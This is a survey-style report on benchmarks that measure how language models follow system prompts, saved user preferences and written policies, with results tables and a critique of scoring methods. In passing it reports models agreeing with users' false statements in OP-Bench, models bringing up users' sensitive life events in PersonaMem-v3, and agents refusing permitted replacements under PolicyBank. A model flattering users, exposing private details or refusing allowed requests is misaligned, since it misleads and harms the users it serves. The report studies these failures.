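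Newer models still make many mistakes in following system prompts. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 507 conversations with system prompts, averaging about 11 turns and 10 marking criteria each. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Pass rates ranged from 52.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73.1% for GPT-5, both with minimal reasoning. The set includes only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these rates are lower than they would be in ordinary use.

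He and colleagues include two kinds of item that are directly relevant to scope, though neither has its own score. In "Conditional" items, the user asks for a certain behaviour under a certain condition. In "Irrelevant Context" items, the user changes the subject completely, and the model should stop using what came before. These items come close to testing over-application, since a model fails if it carries old material into the new topic.

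### Twelve newer models on coding tasks

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, give a more current picture. They placed 25 to 35 rules in each of 60 coding tasks, spread over the places where a coding agent finds its instructions: the system prompt, project files, descriptions of tools and skills, and the user's messages. Twelve models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attempted each task three times. The evaluation then gave every rule its own verdict, based on the files the agent changed and the commands it ran. (A separate pilot pitted contradictory rules against each other.)

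Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. By form of rule, the pooled results were:

| Form of rule | Followed |
|---|---|
| Plain commands and bans | 76.0% |
| Numerical limits | 79.4% |
| Conditional rules | 79.7% |
| Soft preferences and permissions | 90.6% |

Conditional rules therefore scored slightly higher than plain commands, whereas in AGENTIF they scored about 20 points lower. The newer models can't be the whole explanation, because progress should have helped with commands as well. The rules also differ, and a plain command to change a habit can be harder to follow than a conditional rule that asks for an obvious step, such as checking a configuration file after editing it. Neither benchmark compares the same rules with and without conditions across its whole set, so neither ranking isolates the difficulty that the condition adds.

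The ranking in Harness-IF also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, voting three times on each. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of 200 verdicts again, both judges gave a usable verdict in 116 cases and agreed on 62.1% of them. Two judges would often agree by luck, so researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

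Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.163, which implies that *p*ₑ was about 55%. Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33. The 3.7-point lead of conditional rules over commands could easily disappear or reverse under another judge.

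Agreement with human markers was higher in an earlier check, at 69.0% with a kappa of 0.515, but that check used a slightly different voting procedure. Huang and colleagues therefore base their claims on patterns that hold across models and put little weight on exact levels.

### Would the model have done it anyway?

A model can comply with a rule by coincidence. Suppose a project file requires a short summary at the end of each task. If a coding agent writes such summaries without being asked, its compliance is not evidence that the rule had any effect.

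Huang and colleagues therefore reran tasks with the rule removed, using nine models, and recorded their default behaviour. When at least five of the nine models behaved the same way, the researchers labelled the rule as matching the default, opposing it, or neutral. This method produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. The other labels came from earlier curation or have no traceable origin. *Against-prior accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the rules that oppose the default, so a model can score well on it only by changing its behaviour.

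All 12 models did worse by this measure. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 85.9% to 78.6%, and GLM-5.1, which had the smallest drop, fell from 78.8% to 75.2%. The average drop was 5.8 points, which understates the gap because the overall figure includes the against-prior rules, which supplied 52% of the verdicts. On average, models scored about 12 points lower on the against-prior rules than on the remaining rules.

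This result doesn't depend on the judge. Among the 5,013 verdicts made entirely by programs, the drop was larger, averaging 13.1 points, and again appeared for every model.

The 79.7% for conditional rules is an ordinary accuracy, so it includes rules that match what the model does by default. Including them is especially misleading when rules are conditional. An agent that runs the tests after every edit will satisfy "run the tests when you change the parser" each time the parser changes, even if the condition has no influence on it. Against-prior accuracy would discount that success, but it still covers only cases where the condition holds.

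### False triggers go uncounted

The evaluators in Harness-IF mark each rule in a task as a pass, a fail or "not applicable", and they exclude "not applicable" results from the denominator. This is sensible because an agent can't show that it would validate a changed configuration file if none changed. But excluding these cases also hides what the agent did instead.

Suppose a rule requires validation whenever a configuration file changes, which happens in four of ten tasks. An agent that validates only in those four tasks and an agent that validates in all ten both score four out of four on the tasks where the rule applies. On the other six, their misapplication rates are 0% and 100%. Unnecessary validation only wastes time, but a support bot with a rule about suspicious payments could do harm by sending every customer to the fraud team.

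Huang and colleagues classify 20.8% of failures as "overstepping", meaning that the agent broke a ban or exceeded a limit. Despite the name, these are cases of under-application, not over-application, because the rule applied and the agent didn't follow it. For example, an agent might leave a generated cache file behind when a rule forbids such files. Under the paper's definitions, a conditional rule can't fail by overstepping, because it counts as broken only when the agent doesn't do what it requires.

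AGENTIF also does not directly penalize false triggers, where a model follows a rule whose condition does not hold. The evaluation first checks whether each condition holds, and Qi and colleagues exclude the rule if it does not. The condition-checking errors in their analysis must therefore be cases where the model missed a condition that held, and any false triggers would be additional. SysBench and AdvancedIF also leave out false triggers, because their checklists cover only the rules relevant to the turn being marked. In all these benchmarks, a false trigger lowers the score only if it breaks another rule that does apply.

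ComplexBench comes closest to penalising models for following a rule when its condition doesn't hold. The model must always take one branch or another, so it loses marks for following the wrong one. But the same mistake also means it missed the correct branch, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a model tends to follow rules when it shouldn't or ignore them when they apply. A response that carried out both branches might even pass, because the judge is told to check whether it completes the correct branch's task.

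Huang and colleagues found that their language-model judges were sensitive to the distinction between a rule that the model failed to follow and one that had no opportunity to apply. A benchmark that counted false triggers would depend on this distinction for every verdict, so its designers would do better to fix in advance which conditions hold, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Testing the other side of the condition

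In customer service, inputs outside a rule's scope are often ordinary, permissible requests. Suppose an airline lets customers change passengers' details but not the number of passengers. A request to remove a passenger tests whether the agent enforces the ban, and a request to correct a misspelt name tests whether it refuses a change the airline allows.

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, propose ways to audit such tests and argue that a good benchmark needs both requests that violate a policy and requests that the policy permits. Their coverage measure, however, counts only the violating requests. They chose it because nearly every task touches most of the policy, so counting relevant clauses would barely distinguish a good benchmark from a poor one. A test designer who optimised for this measure alone would have no incentive to add permissible requests,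 which are needed to detect false refusals.

Counting false triggers also requires deciding what "if" means. "Validate the file if it changes" doesn't forbid validation at other times, whereas "validate the file only if it changes" does. Unless "if" is read as "only if", an extra validation breaks no rule, and the agent may validate files by habit. The probe that Huang and colleagues used for defaults suggests running the same inputs without the rule to see how often the action occurs anyway. If an agent validates unchanged files in 10% of runs without the rule and 40% with it, the rule has caused validation outside its condition in roughly 30% of runs.

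Some researchers do count errors on this side, including Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi for professional exceptions and Yoon and colleagues for stored preferences.

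## Do models apply a user's preferences where they do not belong?

Users rarely write down the limits of their preferences, so saved preferences are a good place to look for cases where models apply them too broadly. Yoon and colleagues designed BenchPreS to count these cases.

### Personal preferences in formal letters

Each of the 10 invented users in BenchPreS has a memory of about 152 entries. Nearly all are facts, such as details of the user's finances, but five are preferences: a role for the assistant to play, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. The model receives the whole memory and writes a message for one of 39 pairs of recipient and task. For example, it might apply to a bank for a loan, explain a rental history to a tenant screening company, or ask a court clerk for a hearing accommodation. Across 10 users, 39 messages and five preferences,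 there are 1,950 decisions about whether to apply a preference.

Three of the paper's authors independently labelled which preferences belonged in which messages. They marked a preference as applicable only if it would be appropriate and helpful, and kept only unanimous labels. The team also cut the list of recipients and tasks from 49 to 39, dropping cases such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. The judge model, DeepSeek-R1, checked only whether a message followed a given preference, not whether the preference belonged there.

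On average, 1.7 of the five preferences belonged in a message, for totals of 663 preferences to apply and 1,287 to suppress. The table shows six of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Its last column, calculated from these totals, is rule precision, which here means the share of applied preferences that the annotators had marked as applicable.

| Model | Misapplication rate | Appropriate application rate | Rule precision |
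|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.49% | 49.77% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.62% | 82.85% | 34% |

GPT-5.2 applied about 579 preferences that belonged and 527 that did not, so roughly half were out of place. Gemini 3 Pro applied about 588 that belonged and 1,113 that did not. Gemini's precision, the share of applied preferences that belonged, was 35%, barely above the 34% a model would get by applying every preference to every message.

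Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate, but only because it applied few preferences at all. GPT-5.2 had a misapplication rate almost as low, yet it applied 87% of the preferences that belonged. The appropriate application rates of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were within 1.4 points of one another, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. The figures therefore only partly support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models which apply more of the right preferences also apply more of the wrong ones.

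Forgetting was not the main cause of the missed preferences, since all ten models could list every preference in memory.

Some misapplied preferences produced absurd messages. One loan application greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard", and a message to an insurance agent was signed "Rambo". All five models that the team compared by type of preference often used emojis and nicknames where they didn't belong, whereas GPT-5.2 seldom adopted an unsuitable role or format. A judge model also rated how well each message achieved its purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. Putting the preferences in memory lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average from 4.86 to 3.75 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 4.64 to 4.18. DeepSeek V3.2's average didn't fall, although it misapplied 61% of the preferences it should have suppressed, so a misplaced preference doesn't always make a message less effective.

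### Ability and default reading

A model may misapply a preference because it can't detect that the preference is unsuitable, or because it treats every stored preference as a command. Two further experiments on BenchPreS help distinguish between these explanations.

In the first, Yoon and colleagues compared two models, Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised both models' appropriate application rates, but also their misapplication rates. One reasoning trace helps explain why. The model listed a school newsletter format, a sarcastic tone, a schoolteacher's perspective and the nickname "Joker" as requirements, then ticked them off one by one without considering whether they suited the recipient.

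In the second experiment, the team added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms.

| Model | Misapplication, default | Misapplication, with added sentences | Appropriate application, default | Appropriate application, with added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
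| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four to the best. Its misapplication rate fell by 73.68 points while its appropriate application rate fell by only 3.82, which raised its precision from 35% to about 77%. A model that couldn't distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences would have stopped applying both at similar rates. Gemini evidently could already make most of these distinctions, but by default it treated a stored preference as binding everywhere. Jang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other models, which labelled most preferences correctly when they only had to judge them but tended to apply them when they also had to write.

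The explanation fits some models better than others. DeepSeek V3.2 still misapplied 41% of the unsuitable preferences after an explicit instruction to leave them out, and GPT-5.2 misapplied 22%. The new prompt also changed the effect of reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B now had a lower misapplication rate and a higher appropriate application rate than the version without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help models choose which preferences to apply once the prompt makes clear that they should choose.

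### Preferences that steer the content of an answer

BenchPreS is about how a message is written, but preferences about subject matter can also mislead a model. Suppose a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for music to fall asleep to. Both the preference and the request are about music, so memory software may well retrieve the preference, and the model may then recommend fast tracks.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval around such cases. They had a language model invent everyday requests and then preferences that relate to each request in one of three ways. A preference labeled *Ignore* should have no influence on the answer. One labeled *Support* should add suggestions based on it alongside general ones, and one labeled *Dominate* should determine the answer. People checked over 1,000 pairs of requests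 and preferences and initially agreed on 91.86% of them. The final test set has 953 pairs. In the simplest version, a model sees one preference and one request and picks the label.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When the context contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B in 12%, and GPT-5 in none.

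Feng and colleagues infer that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. But they base this on only four models, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, has the lowest score for Ignore in the table. The choice of labels may also make models look worse than they are. A model that picks Support for an irrelevant preference makes a milder error than one that picks Dominate, but both score zero. When Jang and colleagues reduced the labels to two, the models they tested rejected 72% to 81% of the irrelevant preferences that users had stated outright.

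In a second version, models write full answers, and GPT-4.1 rates their errors. The models rarely missed a preference. The common errors were a *filter bubble*, where the answer covers only things that match the preference although general suggestions would also have been welcome, and *redundant information*, where the answer offers both matching and general suggestions although the user needed only one kind. In a filter bubble, the preference may deserve some influence, but the model over-applies it by letting it determine everything the answer covers.

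A reminder to judge whether each preference applied worked very well on BenchPreS but didn't help here. In written answers, models handled 40.0% of preferences correctly without the reminder and 39.5% with it. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the reminder cut the figure from 54.8% to 24.1%. The norms of a letter to a tax office are common knowledge, and the BenchPreS prompt included an instruction to follow them. A request for a gift idea or a playlist gives much weaker clues about which preferences matter, and a reminder doesn't add any.

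### When memory software supplies the distractors

BenchPreS and RPEval put the preferences directly into the context. In many products, memory software first searches a store of past conversations and decides what the model will see. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested this arrangement. They took long conversations involving 20 people, extracted each person's interests and history, and wrote 1,700 test questions in three categories:

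- *Irrelevance* (418 questions): the question doesn't call for anything personal. A user who often talks about cooking might ask how HTTP differs from HTTPS.
- *Repetition* (882 questions): the user asks many different questions about the same interest, and the answers should not all sound alike.
- *Sycophancy* (400 questions): the user states a false fact, takes a one-sided moral position or refers to a past event that never happened, and the model should not simply agree.

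Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% of its original value. The Irrelevance questions come closest to testing what this report calls over-application. On questions entirely unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for restraint without memory, 77.6 with a plain search of past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that builds summaries of the user.

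The memory systems cause part of the problem. They returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant to the question, so the model received only distractors. A stricter similarity filter would remove some of these, but Hu and colleagues also wrote 100 "baiting" questions that resemble a user's interests without being about the user. For these, the entries MemU retrieved had an average similarity to the question of about 80%, so no reasonable threshold would exclude them and the model has to reject them itself. Extra steps that re-rank, filter or compress the memories raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but the most effective ones often lowered scores on a separate test of useful recall, by up to 8.5%.

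The other two categories measure something looser. Agreeing with a false statement is an error whether or not the user has saved any preference. For repetition, Hu and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate

S = 1 − s̄

where s̄ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, a measure that approaches 1 as their meanings converge. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 71.9 without memory to 54.0 with MemU. Some of that fall is what personalization should produce. If a user has a bad knee, good answers to ten questions about exercise will all mention low-impact routines, and they will be more alike than ten answers written for nobody in particular.

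### Repetition and private events

The models in OP-Bench are now old, but *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) tests more recent ones. The researchers resampled pooled records of real social media activity to create 200 user histories, then had GPT-5.5 expand them into invented lives spread over Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, a companion character and a calendar. The average history is about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

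Five of the tasks test whether models refrain from applying preferences where they don't belong. Higher scores are better. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the entire history in context, while the Claude models searched it with file tools, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without personal material | 85.2 | 75.1 | 87.3 | 81.9 |
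| Leave a sensitive life event unmentioned | 64.2 | 38.0 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out preferences that are now unwelcome | 78.5 | 59.7 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Vary a feed after several similar recommendations | 76.0 | 67.3 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| Stop returning to one preference in chat | 96.3 | 91.7 | 80.5 | 92.5 |

The models did fairly well on the general questions, which most resemble OP-Bench's Irrelevance category. Sensitive events were harder and involve a different kind of mistake. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. Few users would want to see that there, even if it were slightly relevant to the choice of hotel. In the feed task, each recommendation may be suitable by itself, and the mistake is in how many of each kind the model makes. To avoid this, the model needs to keep track of what it has already recommended,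 which it can't tell from a single request.

The form of the memory also matters, but its effect varies by model. Jiang and colleagues had each model condense the history into a written profile and then answer from the profile alone. Switching from the full history to the profile lowered GPT-5.5's average score on the first three tasks in the table from 75.4 to 71.0, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0 to 69.9. Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of the sensitive-event cases with the full history and in 6.5% with its profile. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in the profile as safe to use, whereas Gemini treats it as background.

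### Did the user ask for the preference everywhere?

A serious objection to all these scores is that a user who saves "use a humorous tone" and names no exception has literally asked for humour in everything. On this view, Gemini 3 Pro obeyed its users in those 1,113 cases, and the labels are wrong. The BenchPreS prompt gives the objection some support, since it tells the model that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Anthropic's help page *Understanding Claude's personalization features* also gives it some support, since it tells users that their preferences "will be applied to all of your conversations with Claude".

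The first reply is that Yoon and colleagues labelled only clear cases. For example, a man who enjoys jokes clearly doesn't want his tax dispute handled with humour. Speakers leave such limits unsaid because they expect listeners to infer them. Feng and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Paul Grice and summarise it as a principle of economy, in which people use few words and rely on shared knowledge for the rest. A user couldn't feasibly list every recipient who shouldn't receive emojis.

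Even read literally, the BenchPreS prompt doesn't clearly require the model to apply every preference, because the model can consider a preference without following it. The preferences concern the assistant's "responses", and a loan application is both the assistant's response to the user and the user's own letter to a bank, so the wording doesn't settle whether they cover it. The user also may not have given an instruction at all, since the prompt describes the memories as inferred from past conversations. Glennon, in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, describes a similar process in a real product, where Claude extracts preferences from chats and stores them in a running summary. A preference that software has inferred from a few playful conversations is weak evidence of what the user wants in a letter to a court.

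The prompting experiment doesn't refute the objection, because the added sentences supply the exception that the user left out. A model that only followed instructions would also apply every preference before the sentences were added and become selective afterward. But the objection doesn't explain the errors that remained. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 still applied many unsuitable preferences after being explicitly instructed to suppress them. In PersonaMem-v3, too, users had in some cases explicitly asked the assistant to leave a preference out.

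Developers' published guidance allows both readings. Anthropic promises to apply preferences to all conversations, but on the same page describes them as something Claude "should consider". As a practical way around the problem, Anthropic's *Organization preferences in Claude for Government* recommends using these organization-wide settings for instructions that should apply uniformly, such as formal English without contractions, slang or emojis. That advice is more useful to an employer writing a policy than to someone whose preferences the software collected automatically.

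OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of higher-authority instructions. This doesn't settle the case of the comedian and the tax office, because the saved preference and the request for a letter both come from the user and have equal authority. The page also says the Model Spec covers underspecified instructions, especially for agents, which must fill in details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* asks Claude to keep the company's deeper intention in mind when following its more specific guidelines, but that passage concerns Anthropic's own rules. Both companies want models to look beyond the wording of some instructions, but neither passage specifies when a saved preference should apply.

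### Borderline cases

The objection is stronger where reasonable people disagree. Yoon and colleagues removed the 5.7% of candidate preferences on which the three annotators disagreed. One person might think a distinctive layout makes a formal letter easier to read, while another might think it looks out of place. Removing these cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also means that BenchPreS doesn't test how models behave in disputed cases. The annotators were also a small group of three co-authors of one paper, though they differed in age and cultural background.

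In a disputed case, the best response may be neither to apply the preference nor to suppress it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between replies to 500 conversations in five languages. In some conversations the evidence for a preference had become ambiguous, as when a user who had said she preferred savoury food later mentioned exploring local bakeries. The table shows which kind of reply people chose.

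| Reply | Preference clearly stated | Evidence ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% |
| Update to fit new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% |

When the evidence was ambiguous, 59% of replies from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mainly acted on the old preference. The models could usually recognize an acceptable kind of reply, since they picked one 82.4% of the time when choosing from four candidates. But only 36.9% of the replies they wrote themselves were of an acceptable kind.

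Dey and colleagues studied doubt about whether a user still holds a preference, not whether it covers a particular letter. But a person unsure of a preference's scope would probably also want the assistant to ask or offer a choice. That is easy in a conversation, but an agent that answers email unattended can't keep stopping to check, as Yoon and colleagues point out, so it needs a sensible default. In a formal letter, leaving out a joke the user might not want usually does less harm than including it.

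### When a written policy leaves out its own limits

Companies also write rules whose wording doesn't match what they want. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, studied this problem using τ-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. They found three kinds of gap between the policy and the behaviour that the test rewards:

- *Ambiguous scope*. The airline policy says that travel insurance gives a full refund if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons. The test treats these reasons as examples and rewards refunds for other unforeseen circumstances too.
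- *Missing exception*. The shop's policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. The test also allows an identical replacement if the item arrived broken.
- *False dependency*. The policy offers compensation to customers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The test rewards compensation for the delay whether or not they want a change.

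The agents over-apply some rules and under-apply others. An agent that refuses to replace a broken helmet with an identical one over-applies the rule about exchanges. An agent that refuses a refund or compensation under-applies the rule that grants it, because the written condition is narrower than intended. The wording of a saved preference for jokes, by contrast, covers far more than the user meant.

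Choi and colleagues wrote 30 new tasks that depend on these gaps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time on the new airline tasks, compared with 66% on the original ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 30% of the time on the new airline tasks and 62% on the originals. These differences are exaggerated because the team looked for gaps among tasks that four leading models consistently failed. Which answers count as correct is also disputable. Other researchers had treated some of these mismatches as mistakes in τ-Bench's answer key and corrected the key to fit the policy, while Choi and colleagues kept the key and treated the policy as faulty.

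That decision shows a limit of the reply about unstated exceptions. Any competent adult knows that a court clerk doesn't want emojis, so it is reasonable to expect a model to know it too. But nobody could infer from "health or weather reasons" that this airline also refunds other cancellations, and an agent that guessed so might give away money the airline meant to keep. When Choi and colleagues supplied a written clarification of each gap, Gemini 3 Pro's success on the airline tasks rose from 1% to 90%. Success reached 74% with notes that a separate copy of Gemini 3 Pro wrote from developers' explanations of earlier failures, although one note made the agent too lenient until a later case corrected it. With pass-or-fail feedback alone, success reached only 31%, because a failing grade doesn't show which clause of the policy was wrong.

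## Do models find every rule that governs a case in a large rule set?

The airline and shop policies that Choi and colleagues studied left out some of their limits. An agent can also make mistakes under a complete policy, because several clauses of a long document may apply to one case, and overlooking any of them can change the answer. Researchers test for this by giving a model a full set of rules and a case, then recording which rules it uses.

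### Baggage fees, tax forms and basketball contracts

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 816 problems based on 95 rules from three real rulebooks. In the airline problems, the model works out what passengers owe for tickets and bags at American Airlines. In the tax problems, it calculates income tax from US tax forms. In the basketball problems, it decides whether signings and trades comply with National Basketball Association rules, which limit what teams may pay their players.

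The two main scores are rule recall and rule precision. Precision depends only on whether the problem needed the rules the model used. A separate score, application correctness, is the share of used rules that the model applied correctly. The table averages over the rules in each domain.

| | Airline | Basketball | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 10 | 54 | 31 |
| Precision | 100% | 50.4% | 100% |
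| Recall | 72.1% | 30.8% | 90.0% |
| Application correctness | 79.8% | not measured | 82.8% |

The six models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, are now old. On the easiest airline problems, GPT-4o used 62% of the needed rules and got 2% of the totals right, while o1-preview used 89% and got 54% right.

The rules that models missed most often were mainly conditional ones, which apply only in some cases. For example, every checked bag has a base fee, but only some bags have an overweight or oversize fee. In one problem, a bag incurs a $200 overweight fee and a $30 oversize fee, and the policy says to charge only the higher of the two. The model found both fees but missed the rule about combining them, so it charged $230.

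Many of the basketball rules have near-duplicates that apply in different circumstances. For example, the league has three versions of the "mid-level exception", which lets a team sign a player when the ordinary salary limit would prevent it. In one problem, a team's payroll is just under the limit, so it may offer about $8.0 million for the first year. The model instead used the version for teams over the limit, which allows about $12.8 million. A mix-up like this lowers both scores, because the model applies a rule that doesn't govern the case and misses the one that does.

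Zhou and colleagues attribute the perfect precision in the other two domains to clear rules that are hard to confuse, but this is probably only part of the explanation, because they scored the domains differently. For airline and tax problems, GPT-4o read each answer and filled in a form based on the correct calculation, with a field for each expected fee or tax line. For basketball, it marked each of the 54 rules as applied or not. The airline form has no field for rules outside the correct calculation, so it could hardly record that a model had applied an irrelevant rule. All six models scored exactly 100% precision at every level of difficulty, which is consistent with the form guaranteeing the result.

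A solved example in the prompt raised recall in the airline and basketball problems, but it could also lead models to use a rule where it didn't apply. Without the example, the models never used the basketball rule about how free agents count towards a team's salary total. With an example that included this rule, they used it in 23% of the problems that needed it, but only 20% of their uses were in those problems.

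### Five rules out of 200

RuleWeaver, the August 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues, has a much larger rule pool and tests newer models. Its rules began as simple if-then statements that GPT-5.4 extracted from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, such as "If a tank lacks a bubbler, then the water becomes acidic." Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then modified each rule in five rounds. In the first four rounds it made part of the rule more general, added a condition or duty, or reversed the meaning. In the fifth it could do one of these again or make a more drastic change:

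- An *exception* limits the rule, as when a contract rule requires consent before a party assigns the contract to someone else, except where the new party is an affiliate.
- A *conflict* adds a second condition with an incompatible result, which takes priority when it holds. Under one rule, a supplier who makes reasonable efforts to fix a program is not in breach if they fail, but a failure due to fraud counts as a breach.
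- An *ironclad* change adds a requirement that nothing can override, including waivers and other procedures.

The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

Each of the 96 scenarios is a story of about 750 words with a question that takes five rules to answer. Applying one rule often depends on the conclusion from another. The model receives the story, the question and 200 rules, then answers and cites the rules it used by number. The five rules come from the same type of source, such as contracts, in half the scenarios and from a mixture of types in the rest.

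Let *N* be the set of rules that a scenario needs, *C* the set that the model cites, and *A* the cited rules that it also applied correctly, according to a judge model. Then

recall = |*N* ∩ *C*| / |*N*|

precision = |*A*| / |*C*|

where the vertical bars count the rules in a set and *N* ∩ *C* contains the rules in both sets. Suppose a model cites four rules, three of which the scenario needs, and applies two of those three correctly. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision is 2/4, or 50%. Under RuleArena's definition, precision would be 3/4, or 75%.

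The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also marks each answer against criteria written for that scenario. A criterion earns all its points or none:

answer score = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the number of points for criterion *i*, *b*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the points add up to 100. The table gives results for five of the 11 models. In each cell, the first number is for rules from one type of source and the second is for a mixture.

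| Model | Recall | Precision | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% / 59.2% | 55.1% / 56.5% | 32.5 / 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% / 62.5% | 70.4% / 73.7% | 48.1 / 50.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% / 52.1% | 74.6% / 69.5% | 53.8 / 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.0% / 52.1% | 47.4% / 43.1% | 29.7 / 21.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.3% / 39.6% | 61.6% / 75.7% | 27.7 / 33.0 |

The best recall was 72.92% for rules from one type of source and 62.50% for a mixture, so even the best models cited fewer than four of the five needed rules on average. Across all 11 models, mixing the sources lowered recall by 11.93 percentage points, while precision rose slightly. This may be because a story about a contract dispute directs a model to the contract rules, while a needed rule from a how-to guide looks out of place.

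The ranking of the top models is uncertain. With rules from one type of source, GPT-5.5's answer score was 5.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to +16.

### What irrelevant rules do

To measure the effect of the pool, Yu and colleagues ran three models with only the five needed rules, with 100 rules and with 200. MiniMax-M2.7 deteriorated most clearly:

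| | Only the needed rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.8% | 58.5% |
| Precision | 56.2% | 45.3% |
| Answer score | 40.5 | 25.4 |

With no distractors, MiniMax failed to cite about 15% of the needed rules. With 200 rules it failed to cite about 41%, so more than a third of those misses can't be due to the larger pool. The first column also gives an unusually clean measure of application, because every rule in the prompt was relevant. Its precision of 56.2% therefore means that the model misapplied almost half the rules it cited.

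The larger pool also makes the prompt much longer. At 71 words per rule, five rules take up about 360 words and 200 rules take up about 14,000. RuleWeaver doesn't separate the harm done by irrelevant rules from the harm done by length.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of irrelevant rules and extra length separately, using their easiest tax problems. In one version they added tax forms filled with zeros, which had no bearing on the tax owed. In another they added the same amount of meaningless text. The irrelevant forms significantly reduced every model's accuracy, while the meaningless text made little difference. Rules that looked as if they might apply were therefore much more harmful than extra length, at least at this scale. The extra forms may also have given the models more lines to calculate, in which case some of the loss came from added work.

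Irrelevant rules made the models' answers worse, which is also a reason to doubt the 100% precision on tax problems. That score would mean the models never used an irrelevant rule.

*RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm in contract and basketball cases. When passages that resembled the relevant ones but had no bearing on the decision were added, the share of answers that stated all the required grounds rose by an average of 1.02 points. However, the prompts held far fewer distractors than RuleWeaver's, and the basketball prompts included a warning that some of the rules might not apply. An answer could also cite an irrelevant rule and still pass if its required grounds were complete and correct. Longer excerpts from the source documents did lower the share of answers that passed, by an average of 6.67 points.

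### Exceptions and priorities

Yu and colleagues also calculated how often models correctly applied the needed rules, grouped by the kind of modification the rules contained. Each rule went through five rounds of changes, so one rule can count under several kinds. The table shows averages across the 11 models.

| Modification | Needed rules correctly applied |
|---|---|
| Conflict | 42.7% |
| Ironclad requirement | 40.6% |
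| More general wording | 39.7% |
| Added condition or duty | 36.7% |
| Reversed meaning | 35.7% |
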